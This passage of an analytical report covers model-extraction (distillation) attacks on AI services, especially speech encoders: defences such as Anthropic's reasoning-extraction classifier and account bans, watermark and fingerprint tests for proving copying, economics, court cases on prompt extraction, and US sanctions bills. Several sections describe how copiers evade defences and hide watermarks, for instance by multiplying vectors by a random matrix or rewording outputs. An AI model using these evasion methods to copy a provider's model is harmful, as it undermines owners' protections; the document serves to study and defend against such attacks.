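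Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, which makes a model choose words that are likely to harm a student model trained on them. At settings that reduce the original model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 20 per cent, the student's accuracy falls by about 40 per cent. But the altered answers often contain repetitive passages. Libon and colleagues deleted these before training, which needed no extra queries, and the student's accuracy rose well above the level originally reported.

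*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and Haghifam, 2026) tests a student that can give more weight to the most valuable examples. On two sets of mathematics problems, this student recovered substantially more of the teacher's ability than the usual tests suggest. *DistillGuard* (2026) also concludes that current defences fail, even against a simple copier, but it covers only one pair of models. Both are from the Qwen family, and models from the same family may be especially easy to distil from one another.

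A copier who adapts to a defence doesn't always defeat it. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a defence that changes the style of a model's reasoning. A copier who ran the text through DIPPER, a program that rewords and reorders whole paragraphs, still got a student model that performed poorly. DIPPER is an older model, though, and a copier in 2026 could use a much stronger one to rewrite the text.

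For encoders, an obvious and easy next step is to repeat the tests above with a copier who subtracts the average vector, stops before the noise grows and fits one matrix per account.

### Anthropic's results

The largest deployed defence with published results protects Claude's reasoning. On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut copiers' data harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the measure as the number of reasoning tokens that copiers extracted.

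*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes three layers of defence, the first of which restricts access to reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, customers whose API accounts were created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the record of a conversation. Copiers had made such edits to try repeatedly to get protected reasoning. Older models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones.

The second layer is a two-stage classifier that detects attempts to extract reasoning, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic says the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. If that is a rate per request, the classifier would flag fewer than 1,000 of every million honest requests, compared with about 70,000 for the image-query detector at its 7 per cent setting.

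The third layer penalises repeated attempts. Anthropic lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for blocked requests when the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Anthropic also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it called common routes for fraud.

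These defences also burden honest customers. Some developers have to update their software, and customers still pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. Anthropic says it also gave up meaningful revenue by turning away copiers who would have paid for trillions of tokens.

Anthropic measured all of this itself and can count only the extraction it recognises, so the reduction would look larger than it is if a copier used a method that the classifier misses. The result also concerns the amount of data taken, and a rival may need much less than it used to take. If usable examples fell in proportion, a 90 per cent cut from Alibaba's average rate between May and July would still leave 160,000 a day. At that rate, Alibaba could collect 800,000 examples, the number DeepSeek used for its smaller models, in five days. After a 99 per cent cut, it would need 50 days.

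Hidden reasoning is also only part of what a copier can learn from. In Anthropic's test, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. The 8.6-point difference shows that hiding the reasoning helps. Anthropic gives no score for the student before it learned from Claude, so the gain from the summaries alone can't be calculated.

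A speech provider could copy the account bans and identity checks, but the classifier has no obvious counterpart, because Anthropic can look for requests for output that ordinary customers aren't supposed to receive, whereas someone copying a speech encoder requests the same vectors that every customer pays for.

### What a speech service could withhold

The remaining option is to return less to every user. The experiments on speech models give some idea of what would be lost with each restriction, although none tested these restrictions as a defence.

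Returning one layer instead of three would protect some abilities from copying but not others, as Chang and colleagues' experiments with single-layer students showed. The restriction would hurt customers who use one encoder for several jobs, and perhaps those who use it for emotion recognition, which seems to draw on both early and late layers. If customers could choose their layer, a copier could collect all three layers by opening three accounts. The copier wouldn't have to align the data from those accounts, because the extraction loss treats each layer separately.

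Returning a single vector per clip would protect much more, because it removes most of the timing. Customers could still identify speakers, spot keywords or sort recordings by topic, but they could not transcribe speech or work out who speaks when. The provider might also set a minimum clip length to stop copiers from recovering the timing with short, overlapping clips, but a five-second minimum would rule out keyword spotting, where clips often last about a second.

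Lowering the frame rate offers little protection. Meng and colleagues found that averaging pairs of frames didn't harm phone recognition, so most customers would probably accept 25 vectors a second. A copier could still use these vectors by averaging the surrogate's outputs in the same way before comparing them. Averaging four frames at a time might hamper a copier more, but it almost doubled the error rate of the recogniser Meng and colleagues used, so it would also drive away customers who transcribe with similar recognisers.

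A limit on hours of audio would have to be very strict, because Hsu, Li and colleagues' copier did well with ten hours. Ten call-centre workers who each spend five hours a day on the phone produce 50 hours of audio daily, so any limit low enough to stop the copier would cut them off on the first morning. Such a limit might suit a developer testing a prototype, but a copier could pose as several such developers.

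A provider could instead sell one vector per clip to anyone and reserve frame-by-frame output from several layers for customers whose identity and business it has checked. Large customers already sign contracts, so the check would hardly affect them. The burden would fall on students, small companies and independent developers who need transcription. A reseller with a real business and real callers would still pass the check.

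## Tests of methods for proving that a model was copied

If the defences above fail, the owner of an encoder may find a rival service that seems to run a copy of it. To prove this, the owner needs a property that the original and its copies share but independently built models lack. A watermark is a property that the owner adds, while a fingerprint is behaviour the model already has. In another approach, dataset inference, the owner looks for signs that the suspect model has learned from the owner's private training data.

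Researchers report very high confidence for several of these methods, but most tested their method on only a few models that were not copies. None of the tests described below used a speech encoder copied through queries.

### A watermark made of rotated images

Dziedzic and colleagues designed a watermark for image encoders that is meant to survive extraction. SimCLR normally trains an encoder to ignore alterations to an image. To add the watermark, the owner chooses one more kind of alteration, keeps the choice secret, and trains the encoder to detect it. Dziedzic and colleagues used rotation, giving the encoder two copies of each image, one turned by up to 180 degrees and the other by between 180 and 360. They trained the encoder together with a small extra network, the predictor, so that the predictor could tell from the encoder's output vector which range the angle came from.

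To test a suspected copy, the owner runs rotated images through it and feeds the resulting vectors to the predictor. An independently trained encoder scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Copies made with 50,000 unaltered CIFAR10 images scored 61 to 64 per cent, so the mark passed into the copy even though the copier never sent a rotated image. When the copier did rotate the queries, the score rose as high as 78.5 per cent.

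A t-test measures whether such a gap is larger than chance variation would produce:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average scores of the suspect and of an innocent model, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their scores, and n is the number of measurements of each. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were really equally good at the task.

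| Images the copier sent | Queries | Gap in accuracy (points) | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10,000 | 7 | 9.8 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 11 | 15.0 | 1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10,000 | 6 | 8.2 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 50,000 | 9 | 10.6 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

These values of t and p fit a comparison of 30 measurements from each model. In the first row, the denominator of the formula must then be 0.07/9.8, or about 0.7 of a point, so single measurements varied by about 2.8 points. The 7-point gap is about ten times the uncertainty in the averages, so there is no real doubt that the copy and the innocent model differ.

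### How much innocent models differ

A small p-value from this test isn't enough to show that the suspect was copied, because the test compares it with only one independently trained encoder, and others might score higher. Suppose the scores of independently trained encoders had a standard deviation of 3 points. A copy that scored 7 points above their average would be 2.3 standard deviations above it, and about one independently trained encoder in a hundred would score as high. Measuring the same two models more often would make the p-value smaller but wouldn't change that proportion.

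An honestly trained encoder could plausibly carry information about rotation, since predicting an image's rotation is a known self-supervised training task, as Dziedzic and colleagues mention. They also say that the method depends on the assumption that honestly trained models don't carry this information.

A copier might be able to hide the mark without knowing what it is. The predictor takes vectors in the owner's coordinates, but the copier can multiply every vector by a random invertible matrix without making the copy less useful. The predictor's accuracy would then probably fall to chance. The owner could train a new predictor on the suspect's vectors, but it would pick up any information about rotation in them, whether or not it came from copying. Dziedzic and colleagues think removal is unlikely to succeed because the copier would have to find the secret alteration, but they leave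 a full study of adaptive copiers to future work.

Comparing the vectors directly would be even less reliable. Dziedzic and colleagues measured the average distance between a CIFAR10 encoder's vectors and those of other models. The distance was 34.1 for a separately trained encoder and 14.6 for a copy trained with squared error on 50,000 queries. But a copy trained with InfoNCE was at 40.0, further away than the separately trained encoder. InfoNCE compares only the directions of vectors, so the copy's vectors can have different lengths from the target's.

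A speech provider could use the same method with a secret alteration of the audio, such as a faint echo with one of two delays. The provider would have to train or retrain the encoder with this mark and see the suspect's vectors.

### Watermarks for stolen weights

Someone who steals an encoder's weights can put a classifier on top and sell only the labels, so the owner never sees the encoder's output vectors. Lv, Li and colleagues (2022) designed a watermark for this case in *SSL-WM*. They train the encoder to give nearly the same vector to every input that contains a secret pattern, whatever else is in it. Any classifier built on the encoder will then tend to give all these inputs the same label.

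The owner sends the suspect inputs with and without the pattern and compares how varied the labels are, using the Shannon entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of inputs that receive label i. If ordinary images spread evenly over ten classes, the entropy is 3.3 bits. If every marked image comes back as "lorry", it is zero. Lv and colleagues convert the difference into an outlier score and accuse a model if it scores above 3. Across image and text tasks, stolen encoders scored 33.5 on average, while the highest score for a clean model was 1.22.

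The method works against someone who has the weights, but there is little reason to expect the mark to pass into a copy made through queries. The copier's ordinary images don't contain the pattern, so the target's answers show little about how it would treat images that do. Dziedzic and colleagues rejected secret patterns because a copier might not pick up the mark.

SSLGuard, an older watermark for image encoders, hides a secret key that the owner recovers from the encoder's vectors. Lv and colleagues found that SSLGuard could not identify stolen encoders inside three image classifiers, where the owner sees only labels. The comparison used encoders whose weights had been stolen, so it does not show whether the key would survive extraction.

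A thief could also try to use an ownership test to claim the model as their own. Another watermark makes classifiers mislabel any image that carries a certain patch. Lv and colleagues computed a new patch from the finished encoder that had the same effect 92 per cent of the time, and a thief could do this too. They object similarly to a fingerprinting method, which can show that two models are related but not which came first. An owner could reduce this risk by depositing the secret pattern or test inputs with a third party before releasing the model.

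### Traces of the training data

Dataset inference requires no watermark. A classifier usually places its training examples further from the boundary between classes than new examples, and a copy can inherit this difference. The owner therefore runs private training data and comparable public data through the suspected model and tests whether the private data tends to lie further from the boundary.

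Encoders have no class boundaries, so Dziedzic and colleagues compared training losses instead, using the projection head left over from training. Four tests on self-supervised encoders showed no sign of the effect, with p-values between 0.79 and 1.0. Tests on ordinary classifiers were inconsistent, with five of nine giving a p-value below 0.05. Dziedzic and colleagues suspect that encoders memorise less because their training alters the images so heavily. The same may be true of HuBERT, which is trained on audio with randomly placed gaps.

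Even a more sensitive version of dataset inference could lead to a false accusation of copying if the training data were public. HuBERT Base and the small model that Chi and colleagues trained without a teacher both learned from LibriSpeech, but the small model isn't a copy of HuBERT. Dataset inference would be more useful to a company that had trained on its own customer calls, although the company might have to let an outside examiner hear them.

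### A fingerprint for speech synthesisers

*TTS-Guard* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fingerprint for text-to-speech models that imitate a voice from a short reference clip. The owner picks two similar voices, A and B, and adds a faint disturbance to a clip of A. The disturbance is optimised so that the owner's model imitates B when given the clip, while unrelated models still imitate A. The owner then gives the suspect model the clip with 20 different sentences to speak, and uses a speaker-recognition model to count how often the output is closer to B's voice than to A's.

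Yue and colleagues used five public models, including XTTS and CosyVoice 2, to test a method for proving that a model was copied. They assumed that the thief had the model's files and had altered them to disguise their origin.

| What the thief did to the model | Queries answered in B's voice (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 |
| Fine-tuned a small set of added weights | 93 |
| Stored the weights with 4 bits each | 86 |
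| Removed half of the weights | 82 |
| Distilled it into a smaller model | 62 |

Deliberately erasing the fingerprint is possible but damages the model. After 110 processor-hours of fine-tuning to remove the fingerprint, 55 per cent of answers were still in B's voice, and the naturalness score had fallen from 4.10 to 3.32 out of 5.

The distillation result is the closest to extraction, but the owner had an advantage they would not have against an outsider. Yue and colleagues optimised the disturbance against a set of models that included a distilled version of the original, and they assume that the thief keeps the part of the original that encodes the speaker's voice. A copier who trains a new model on purchased speech would have to supply that part themselves. A synthesiser that offers only a fixed list of voices, like Kokoro, may not accept a reference clip.

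Unrelated models answered in B's voice in 5.8 per cent of queries, but this figure is probably too low. For each protected model, Yue and colleagues measured this rate on the other four models and one commercial service, but they had already optimised the disturbance not to work on those four models. Without that step, the rate was 18.7 per cent, and the rate for a model that the owner has never seen could be closer to that figure.

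There are also problems with the statistics. Yue and colleagues assume that an unrelated model gives B's voice half the time, like a coin toss. The probability of at least k such answers in 20 is then

P = [C(20, k) + C(20, k+1) + … + C(20, 20)] / 2²⁰,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k queries out of 20. They accuse a model at 14 or more, intending to wrongly accuse at most 5 per cent of innocent models. But a coin toss gives 14 or more nearly 6 per cent of the time, so the threshold should be 15. Even 20 out of 20 has a probability of only about one in a million, so the p-values below 10⁻¹² that they report can't come from this test.

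The coin-toss assumption also conflicts with the measured rate of 5.8 per cent, and the choice between them greatly affects whether the owner can detect a distilled copy. If unrelated models give B's voice 5.8 per cent of the time, four such answers in 20 are enough for an accusation at the 5 per cent level, and a distilled copy would almost always give more than four. Under the coin-toss assumption, the threshold is 15, and the owner would detect a distilled copy only 17 per cent of the time. Around 105 queries would raise that to 80 per cent if the answers were independent. Answers to the same clip may well not be independent, in which case the owner should use many pairs of voices.

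### How many accusations would be correct

Yue and colleagues report that, in 1,000 trials with 20 queries each, they caught 99.8 per cent of derived models and wrongly accused 4.7 per cent of unrelated ones. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 speech services, ten of which run copies. At those rates, the owner would catch all ten copies but also accuse about 47 unrelated services, so about 18 per cent of the accusations would be correct. With their strictest setting, which uses 40 queries, the researchers wrongly accused 0.4 per cent of unrelated models. At that rate, the owner would make about ten correct accusations and four false ones.

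An owner can improve these odds by testing only services that are already suspect because of other evidence, such as an unusual pattern of queries from one account shortly before the rival product appeared. A positive result then confirms an existing suspicion and doesn't have to be sufficient proof on its own.

### Watermarks that pass from outputs into a student

A model owner who sells synthetic speech can also watermark the speech itself, in the hope that any model trained on it will reproduce the watermark. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive. *LambdaMark* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents one designed mainly to protect people from unauthorised voice cloning, but sellers of synthetic speech could use it too.

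LambdaMark first turns a recording into 25 vectors a second with a public audio encoder. A small network turns a 32-bit message into a direction f, and the system adds the same shift,

δ = α ‖z‖ f,

to every vector. Here ‖z‖ is the average length of the recording's vectors and α sets the strength. Another model, SemanticVocoder, turns the shifted vectors back into sound. To find the mark, the detector encodes the audio again and averages the vectors over the clip, which preserves the shared shift.

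Li and colleagues fine-tuned three audio generators on 2,500 marked recordings and produced 100 clips with each. The table shows how many of each generator's 100 clips the detector recognised, for recordings from LibriSpeech and from VCTK, a dataset of English speakers with varied accents.

| Generator | Weights fine-tuned | LibriSpeech | VCTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | All | 99 | 98 |
| SemanticVocoder | All | 100 | 100 |
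| SemanticVocoder | Small added set | 100 | 100 |
| AudioLDM2 | Main network | 89 | 96 |
| AudioLDM2 | Small added set | 69 | 83 |

The perfect scores for SemanticVocoder are the weakest evidence, because the watermark uses the same model to produce the marked audio. The YourTTS results are more impressive because, with only 100 marked recordings, the detector recognised 99 of 100 YourTTS clips, compared with 59 for AudioLDM2.

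The detector raised no false alarms on 100 clips from generators that had not trained on the marked recordings, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. A stricter comparison would use generators fine-tuned on the same recordings without the mark.

The evidence is weaker for synthesisers that build speech from a fixed set of sound tokens. On Spark-TTS, one such model, the detector recovered 74 per cent of the message bits, and only after Li and colleagues had strengthened the mark. That is about 24 of 32 bits, a match that would occur by chance in about one in 290 clips. It would be useful evidence against one suspected source, but if the owner compared the clip with the messages of 1,000 customers, three or four would match this closely by chance.

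A copier could also process the speech before training on it. After compression with EnCodec, a neural audio codec, the detector recognised the mark in only 70 of 100 LibriSpeech clips. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested other watermarks in *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* and found that no single way of hiding a mark survived every kind of processing by other speech models. Mixing in unmarked speech might dilute the mark further, and a developer who gathers audio from several providers would do this without intending to.

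An embedding service could add a shift like LambdaMark's directly to the vectors it returns, but a copier could remove most of the shift by subtracting the vectors' average, as with noise that has a constant offset.

The best evidence that a watermark can pass through distillation comes from language models. In TextSeal, which Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, developed at Meta, a secret key and the three preceding tokens determine a number Rᵥ between 0 and 1 for every candidate token v. The model then chooses the token with the largest value of

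Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ),

where pᵥ is the probability it gives to v. If "big" and "large" each have a probability of 0.5 and their numbers are 0.9 and 0.3, the values are 0.81 and 0.09, so the model writes "big". Averaged over random keys, each token still appears with its normal probability. But anyone with the key can see that the chosen tokens have unusually high numbers. TextSeal switches between two keys so that the same prompt doesn't always produce the same text.

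Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write watermarked solutions to mathematics problems and trained a 3-billion-parameter student on 2,352 of them. The student's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 64.5 to 79.9 per cent, so the watermark did not spoil the training data. The student also preferred tokens with high numbers, with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶. The researchers give 10⁻¹¹⁰ elsewhere for what appears to be the same experiment, but even the weaker figure leaves no reasonable doubt that the student picked up the watermark.

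The basic detector's false alarm rate also stayed within the promised limit when tested on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages. This test was much more thorough than those of the speech methods, but it covered the detection of marked text, not student models.

However, the distillation test requires unusual access that a commercial service might not allow. The owner feeds the marked solutions into the suspect model and reads its most likely next token at every position. Sander and colleagues obtained between 1.4 and 2.2 million usable predictions this way for each watermark they tested. The owner would also have to guess which of its answers the copier had used.

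The method doesn't transfer directly to HuBERT, because an encoder doesn't choose among likely outputs. The same recording should always give the same vectors, and a secret key can change them only by making them slightly wrong. The method suits speech synthesisers that generate sound tokens at random, and Liu, Li and colleagues mention two existing watermarks that steer the choice of tokens.

### A test on a copied speech encoder

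In the missing experiment, researchers would train an encoder like HuBERT Base once with a watermark and once without. They would copy both versions with ten hours of audio and again with 100 hours, using surrogates with different architectures. In some runs they would also try to hide the copying, for example by multiplying the vectors by a random matrix, fine-tuning the copy on other audio, or training it on clusters of the target's vectors, as DiceHuBERT does.

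The innocent models are just as important and should include surrogates trained without querying the target, encoders trained from scratch on the same recordings, and models distilled from a different public encoder. The last group matters because two companies may both start from WavLM, which would give their products a legitimate reason to resemble each other. Independently trained encoders can also produce embeddings with similar geometry, as Jha and colleagues found for text.

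Experimenters should fix the threshold for an accusation in advance and count false accusations per model, because results from thousands of clips on one innocent encoder are little evidence of how the test will perform on another. If the test accused none of 20 innocent models, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 14 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 innocent models with no false accusations. Training 300 small models at DistilHuBERT's 55 processor-hours each would take 16,500 processor-hours, about eight times as many as training HuBERT Base.

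Finally, the experimenters should repeat the test with less access to the suspect model. An owner might receive vectors for every frame, one vector per clip, or only the labels from a keyword spotter built on the suspect model. The last case is the hardest, and a copier who wants to avoid detection can limit the owner to it by never selling the vectors.

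## What copying does to a provider's revenue and legal position

An owner who proves that a rival copied its model still has to show that the copying did harm. The usual argument is that copying a model costs much less than pretraining one, and that the provider earns less when customers buy the copy instead of the original. On this argument, companies then have less reason to train such models or to let outsiders query them.

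Pat Harrigan, a Republican in the US Congress, has made a version of this argument. He thinks China can stay six to 12 months behind American companies and copy their models for "5 to 10% of the spend" (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Harrigan gave no source for the percentage, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of the revenue that any provider has lost to a copy.

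### What pretraining costs

HuBERT Base was cheap to train by current standards. Its training used free audio and took about 2,000 processor-hours. Kokoro's developer rented a graphics processor for about a dollar an hour, and at that rate repeating the HuBERT run would cost roughly $2,000. The original researchers also had to pay for salaries and failed experiments, but someone who follows their published method doesn't.

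Later models learned from far more audio. Meta's Omnilingual encoders, released in November 2025, have up to 7 billion parameters. Google described its Universal Speech Model in 2023 and has kept the weights private.

| Model | Hours of training audio | Can anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Base | 960 | Yes |
| WavLM Large | 94,000 | Yes |
| Canary-1B-v2 | more than 640,000 | Yes |
| Omnilingual encoders | 4.3 million | Yes |
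| Whisper large-v3 | 5 million | Yes |
| Universal Speech Model | 12 million | No |

Human labelling can cost more than computing. If transcribers charge a dollar per minute of audio, transcribing the 227,000 human-labelled hours used to train Canary would cost $13.6 million. Gemini 3 Flash, at about 13 cents per hour of audio, would transcribe the same hours for about $30,000. Copying therefore saves the most when the original developer paid people to label data, and much less when the developer trained on free audiobooks.

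### What a copier still pays for

Queries are a small part of a copier's costs. Queries cost $16 for Clarifai's image encoder and $88 for OpenAI's text encoder. Ten hours of Google's audio embeddings would cost $5.76. For the OpenAI copy, computing cost more than twice as much as the queries. An engineer on $150,000 a year who spent three months on that copy would cost $37,500, over a hundred times as much as the queries and computing combined.

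Someone copying a model also needs suitable recordings. LibriSpeech is free, but making a copy that works on phone calls requires recordings of phone calls, and the callers may not have agreed to this use. Anyone who wants to sell the copy then has to pay for servers, support and marketing, as the original provider does.

Higher prices are therefore a poor defence. If OpenAI had charged ten times as much, the copier would have paid about $800 more, but every honest customer's bill would have gone up tenfold.

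Harrigan's figure of 5 to 10 per cent isn't absurd, since DistilHuBERT needed less than 3 per cent of the processor-hours that HuBERT did. But the DistilHuBERT figure covers only computing, and the resulting model was weaker. Harrigan was referring to everything a company spends to keep up with the best language models, and nobody has compared that spending with and without copying.

### When a weaker copy takes customers

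A weaker copy can replace the original if it saves a customer more money than its extra mistakes cost. For an hour of audio, the customer should switch if

p − p̂ > n(ê − e)c,

where p and p̂ are the prices of the original and the copy, e and ê are their error rates, n is the number of words or clips in the hour, and c is the cost of one mistake.

HuBERT and DistilHuBERT can stand in for an original model and its copy. Suppose each mistake costs the customer one cent. In keyword spotting, DistilHuBERT makes about 12 more mistakes than HuBERT per hour of one-second clips, which adds 12 cents. In transcription, it makes about 670 more per hour of speech, which adds $6.70. Gemini 3 Flash transcribes an hour for about 13 cents, so even a free recogniser with that many extra errors would be more expensive for anyone who has to correct them. A broadcaster who only wants to search old programmes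 might accept the errors, because a few wrong words rarely stop a search from working.

Large customers have the strongest reason to copy a model for their own use. A company that embeds 100,000 hours of audio a month would pay Google $57,600 at the standard rate. An in-house copy needs no sales team and only has to work on that company's recordings.

Some copying doesn't reduce the provider's sales. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a customer there who uses a copy of it would not have paid Anthropic, and the copiers themselves pay for their queries. The provider loses revenue when the copy competes in countries where the original is sold.

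A weaker copy can also win customers by looking better than it is. According to Defense One, an April 2026 White House memo, NSTM-4, warns that foreign companies can offer products that look comparable on "select benchmarks" at a much lower cost. A customer who relies on those benchmarks could buy a copy that performs worse than the original on their own tasks. The copies of CLIP and Clarifai's encoder, which did well on traffic signs and handwritten digits, could have misled a buyer this way.

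### Whether lost sales stop investment

Copying discourages investment only if it makes a profitable project unprofitable. Suppose a model costs F to train and would earn R, after running costs, at an even rate over a life of T years. A copy appears after t years and takes a share s of the remaining sales. Training the model still pays if

R[1 − s(1 − t/T)] > F.

For example, a model might cost $1 million, earn $1.5 million over two years if nobody copied it, and lose half its customers when a copy appears. If the copy arrives after six months, the model earns about $940,000 and the provider loses money. If it arrives after a year, the model earns $1.125 million and is still worth training. A model that would have earned $3 million without a copy would cover its cost in either case. The formula leaves out price cuts, which could hurt the provider more than losing customers does.

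So the danger is greatest for projects that were barely worth doing. The legal guide Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about prompts that get a model to reveal confidential instructions. It predicts that if courts treated such prompts as lawful reverse engineering, new companies would enter the market and original innovation would suffer "at the margins". New competitors also bring lower prices, so part of what the provider loses goes to its customers.

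### Most speech encoders are already free

Most well-known speech encoders have public weights, so no one needs to extract them. Anyone can download the exact weights of HuBERT or WavLM, while copying either model through queries takes more work and gives a worse model. Of the six models in the table above, only Google's is closed. Someone who wants a smaller model can train one on public audio, as Chi and colleagues did.

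Free encoders also limit how much a provider can earn from a closed one. Suppose that on some task the best free encoder scores 90 and a closed one scores 92. Customers will pay only for the two extra points. A copier who starts from the free encoder and closes 60 per cent of the gap gains only 1.2 points, for a score of 91.2. Free releases have probably cost sellers of speech representations far more than copiers have, and may be one reason so few companies sell these representations.

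This objection is weaker where licences restrict commercial use, as Meta's does for its MMS speech models. A company could have a commercial reason to copy such a model, although a company willing to break a provider's terms might ignore the licence instead.

It doesn't apply to models that remain closed, such as Google's encoder, the audio side of Gemini Embedding 2, and the synthetic voices sold by Google, OpenAI and ElevenLabs. Their owners may have recordings that nobody else can use, such as customer calls or sessions with paid voice actors. They may also have human transcripts, corrections from users, and audio in languages that public collections barely cover.

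It is unclear how much of this a copier could get through queries. Distillation seems to help most on difficult recordings, which makes a specialised model worth copying. However, a small student model learned little more from HuBERT Large than from HuBERT Base. The best target may be a service that does one valuable job, such as transcribing medical dictation, because the copier can send typical recordings and get back finished transcripts.

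### Contracts and trade secrets

Many providers forbid customers to train competing models on the service's output. A provider can close the account of a customer who breaks this rule, or sue. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and a developer who collects synthetic speech from other customers, as Kokoro's developer tried to do, may never have accepted the synthesiser's terms. A provider that sues would also have to quantify its losses, which is hard when nobody knows how many customers it lost to the copy.

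Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, but the federal statute doesn't forbid reverse engineering, or learning how a product works by examining it. In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, a federal court in Massachusetts had a chance to decide how this applies to an AI service. OpenEvidence, whose product answers doctors' medical questions, sued in February 2025. It accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get into the service and then prompting the model to reveal its hidden instructions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*.

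JD Supra reports Pathway's defence that querying a model through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether details can still be a trade secret if the model's outputs freely reveal them. Chambers, however, notes that breaching an existing duty counts as an improper way to obtain a secret. A customer who had agreed not to extract anything might therefore be liable.

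The court never answered these questions. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence then dropped the Pathway case in October 2025 to pursue the same claims against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Only the Doximity case remained after a third suit, against Veracity Health, ended in a settlement, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports.

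Even a ruling for OpenEvidence might not help the owner of a speech encoder. OpenEvidence had tried to hide its instructions, whereas an embedding service sells its vectors to every customer. The weights are a better candidate for a trade secret, but a copier who trains a surrogate never obtains them. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) discusses the more relevant question of whether it is lawful to learn from a model's ordinary outputs, in connection with DeepSeek and ChatGPT.

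### Copyright and unfair competition

Copyright gives the provider little protection. In March 2025, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to qualify for US copyright, and a vector has no human author. A transcript contains someone's words, but any rights in them belong to the speaker or writer, not to the company that ran the recogniser. The surrogate also doesn't contain the provider's code or weights.

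A Beijing court has also protected a model under unfair competition law rather than copyright. Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, had a model that turns photographs into comic-style pictures, and it sued the company behind B612, a rival camera app. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin on appeal on 31 March 2025, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). China Law & Practice's *First-Ever AI Parameters Ruling; New Pharma Strategy; and Market Access Restrictions Eased* (2025) reports that no Chinese court had previously held that a model's structure and parameters are competitive interests protected by this law.

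The ruling probably doesn't cover extraction, though. According to MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025), the rival had put the architecture and parameters of Douyin's model into its app. A surrogate has different parameters and often a different architecture, so the owner of the target model would have to persuade a court that copying a model's behaviour is also unfair.

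Existing US law is also hard to enforce against companies abroad. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, considers the main computer-fraud and trade-secret statutes probably inadequate against large campaigns with state connections. *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, says enforcement is difficult because American courts struggle to reach foreign defendants and owners struggle to link a rival's abilities to particular outputs.

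### Sanctions bills in Congress

The U.S. House bill *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would have the government identify and publicly name foreign companies that extract closed American models. The Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) uses almost the same definition of extraction but has harsher penalties.

| | House bill, as introduced | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology) | Officials vote on whether to add a copier | Officials must add every copier they identify |
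| Freezing a copier's property in the US | President may do it | President must do it |
| Way out | Use of the penalty is optional | President may waive it by certifying that this is in the national interest |

A House committee approved its bill 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). 虎嗅网 reported in July that the full House had passed it, but 何's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026), published later that month, mentions only the committee vote, and The Lobby's tracker listed the House vote as pending.

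Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that optional penalties give the president more leverage, because he can withhold them if a company stops copying. The waiver in the Senate bill keeps some of that leverage. The article also sees value in the investigations that both bills require, since they could show how much each Chinese laboratory depends on distillation.

Both definitions include any closed model with an American owner, so they would cover speech encoders as well as language models. Someone who trains a model on a service's output, in breach of terms that specifically forbid it, commits a "model extraction attack" even if they use their own name and pay for every query. Any foreign person who does this can be targeted for penalties, wherever they live. Although Congress clearly has larger operations in mind, a hobbyist in France who trained a small voice model on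 an American company's synthetic speech could fit the wording, while an American who did the same would not.

何 reports criticism of this reliance on companies' private terms, which differ and can change often. Critics would instead require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That standard would spare hobbyists, but it might also spare the most likely copier of a speech encoder, who can collect ten hours of outputs through a few honestly registered accounts. The critics also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it names. This seems reasonable, because little of the evidence for the 2026 accusations is public.

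The bills let officials infer a copier's purpose from the volume and pattern of queries, the use of several accounts, and timing that matches a rival model's development. These signs fit the campaigns against Claude much better than they fit an attack that needs only 3,000 audio clips.

### What the US government has done so far

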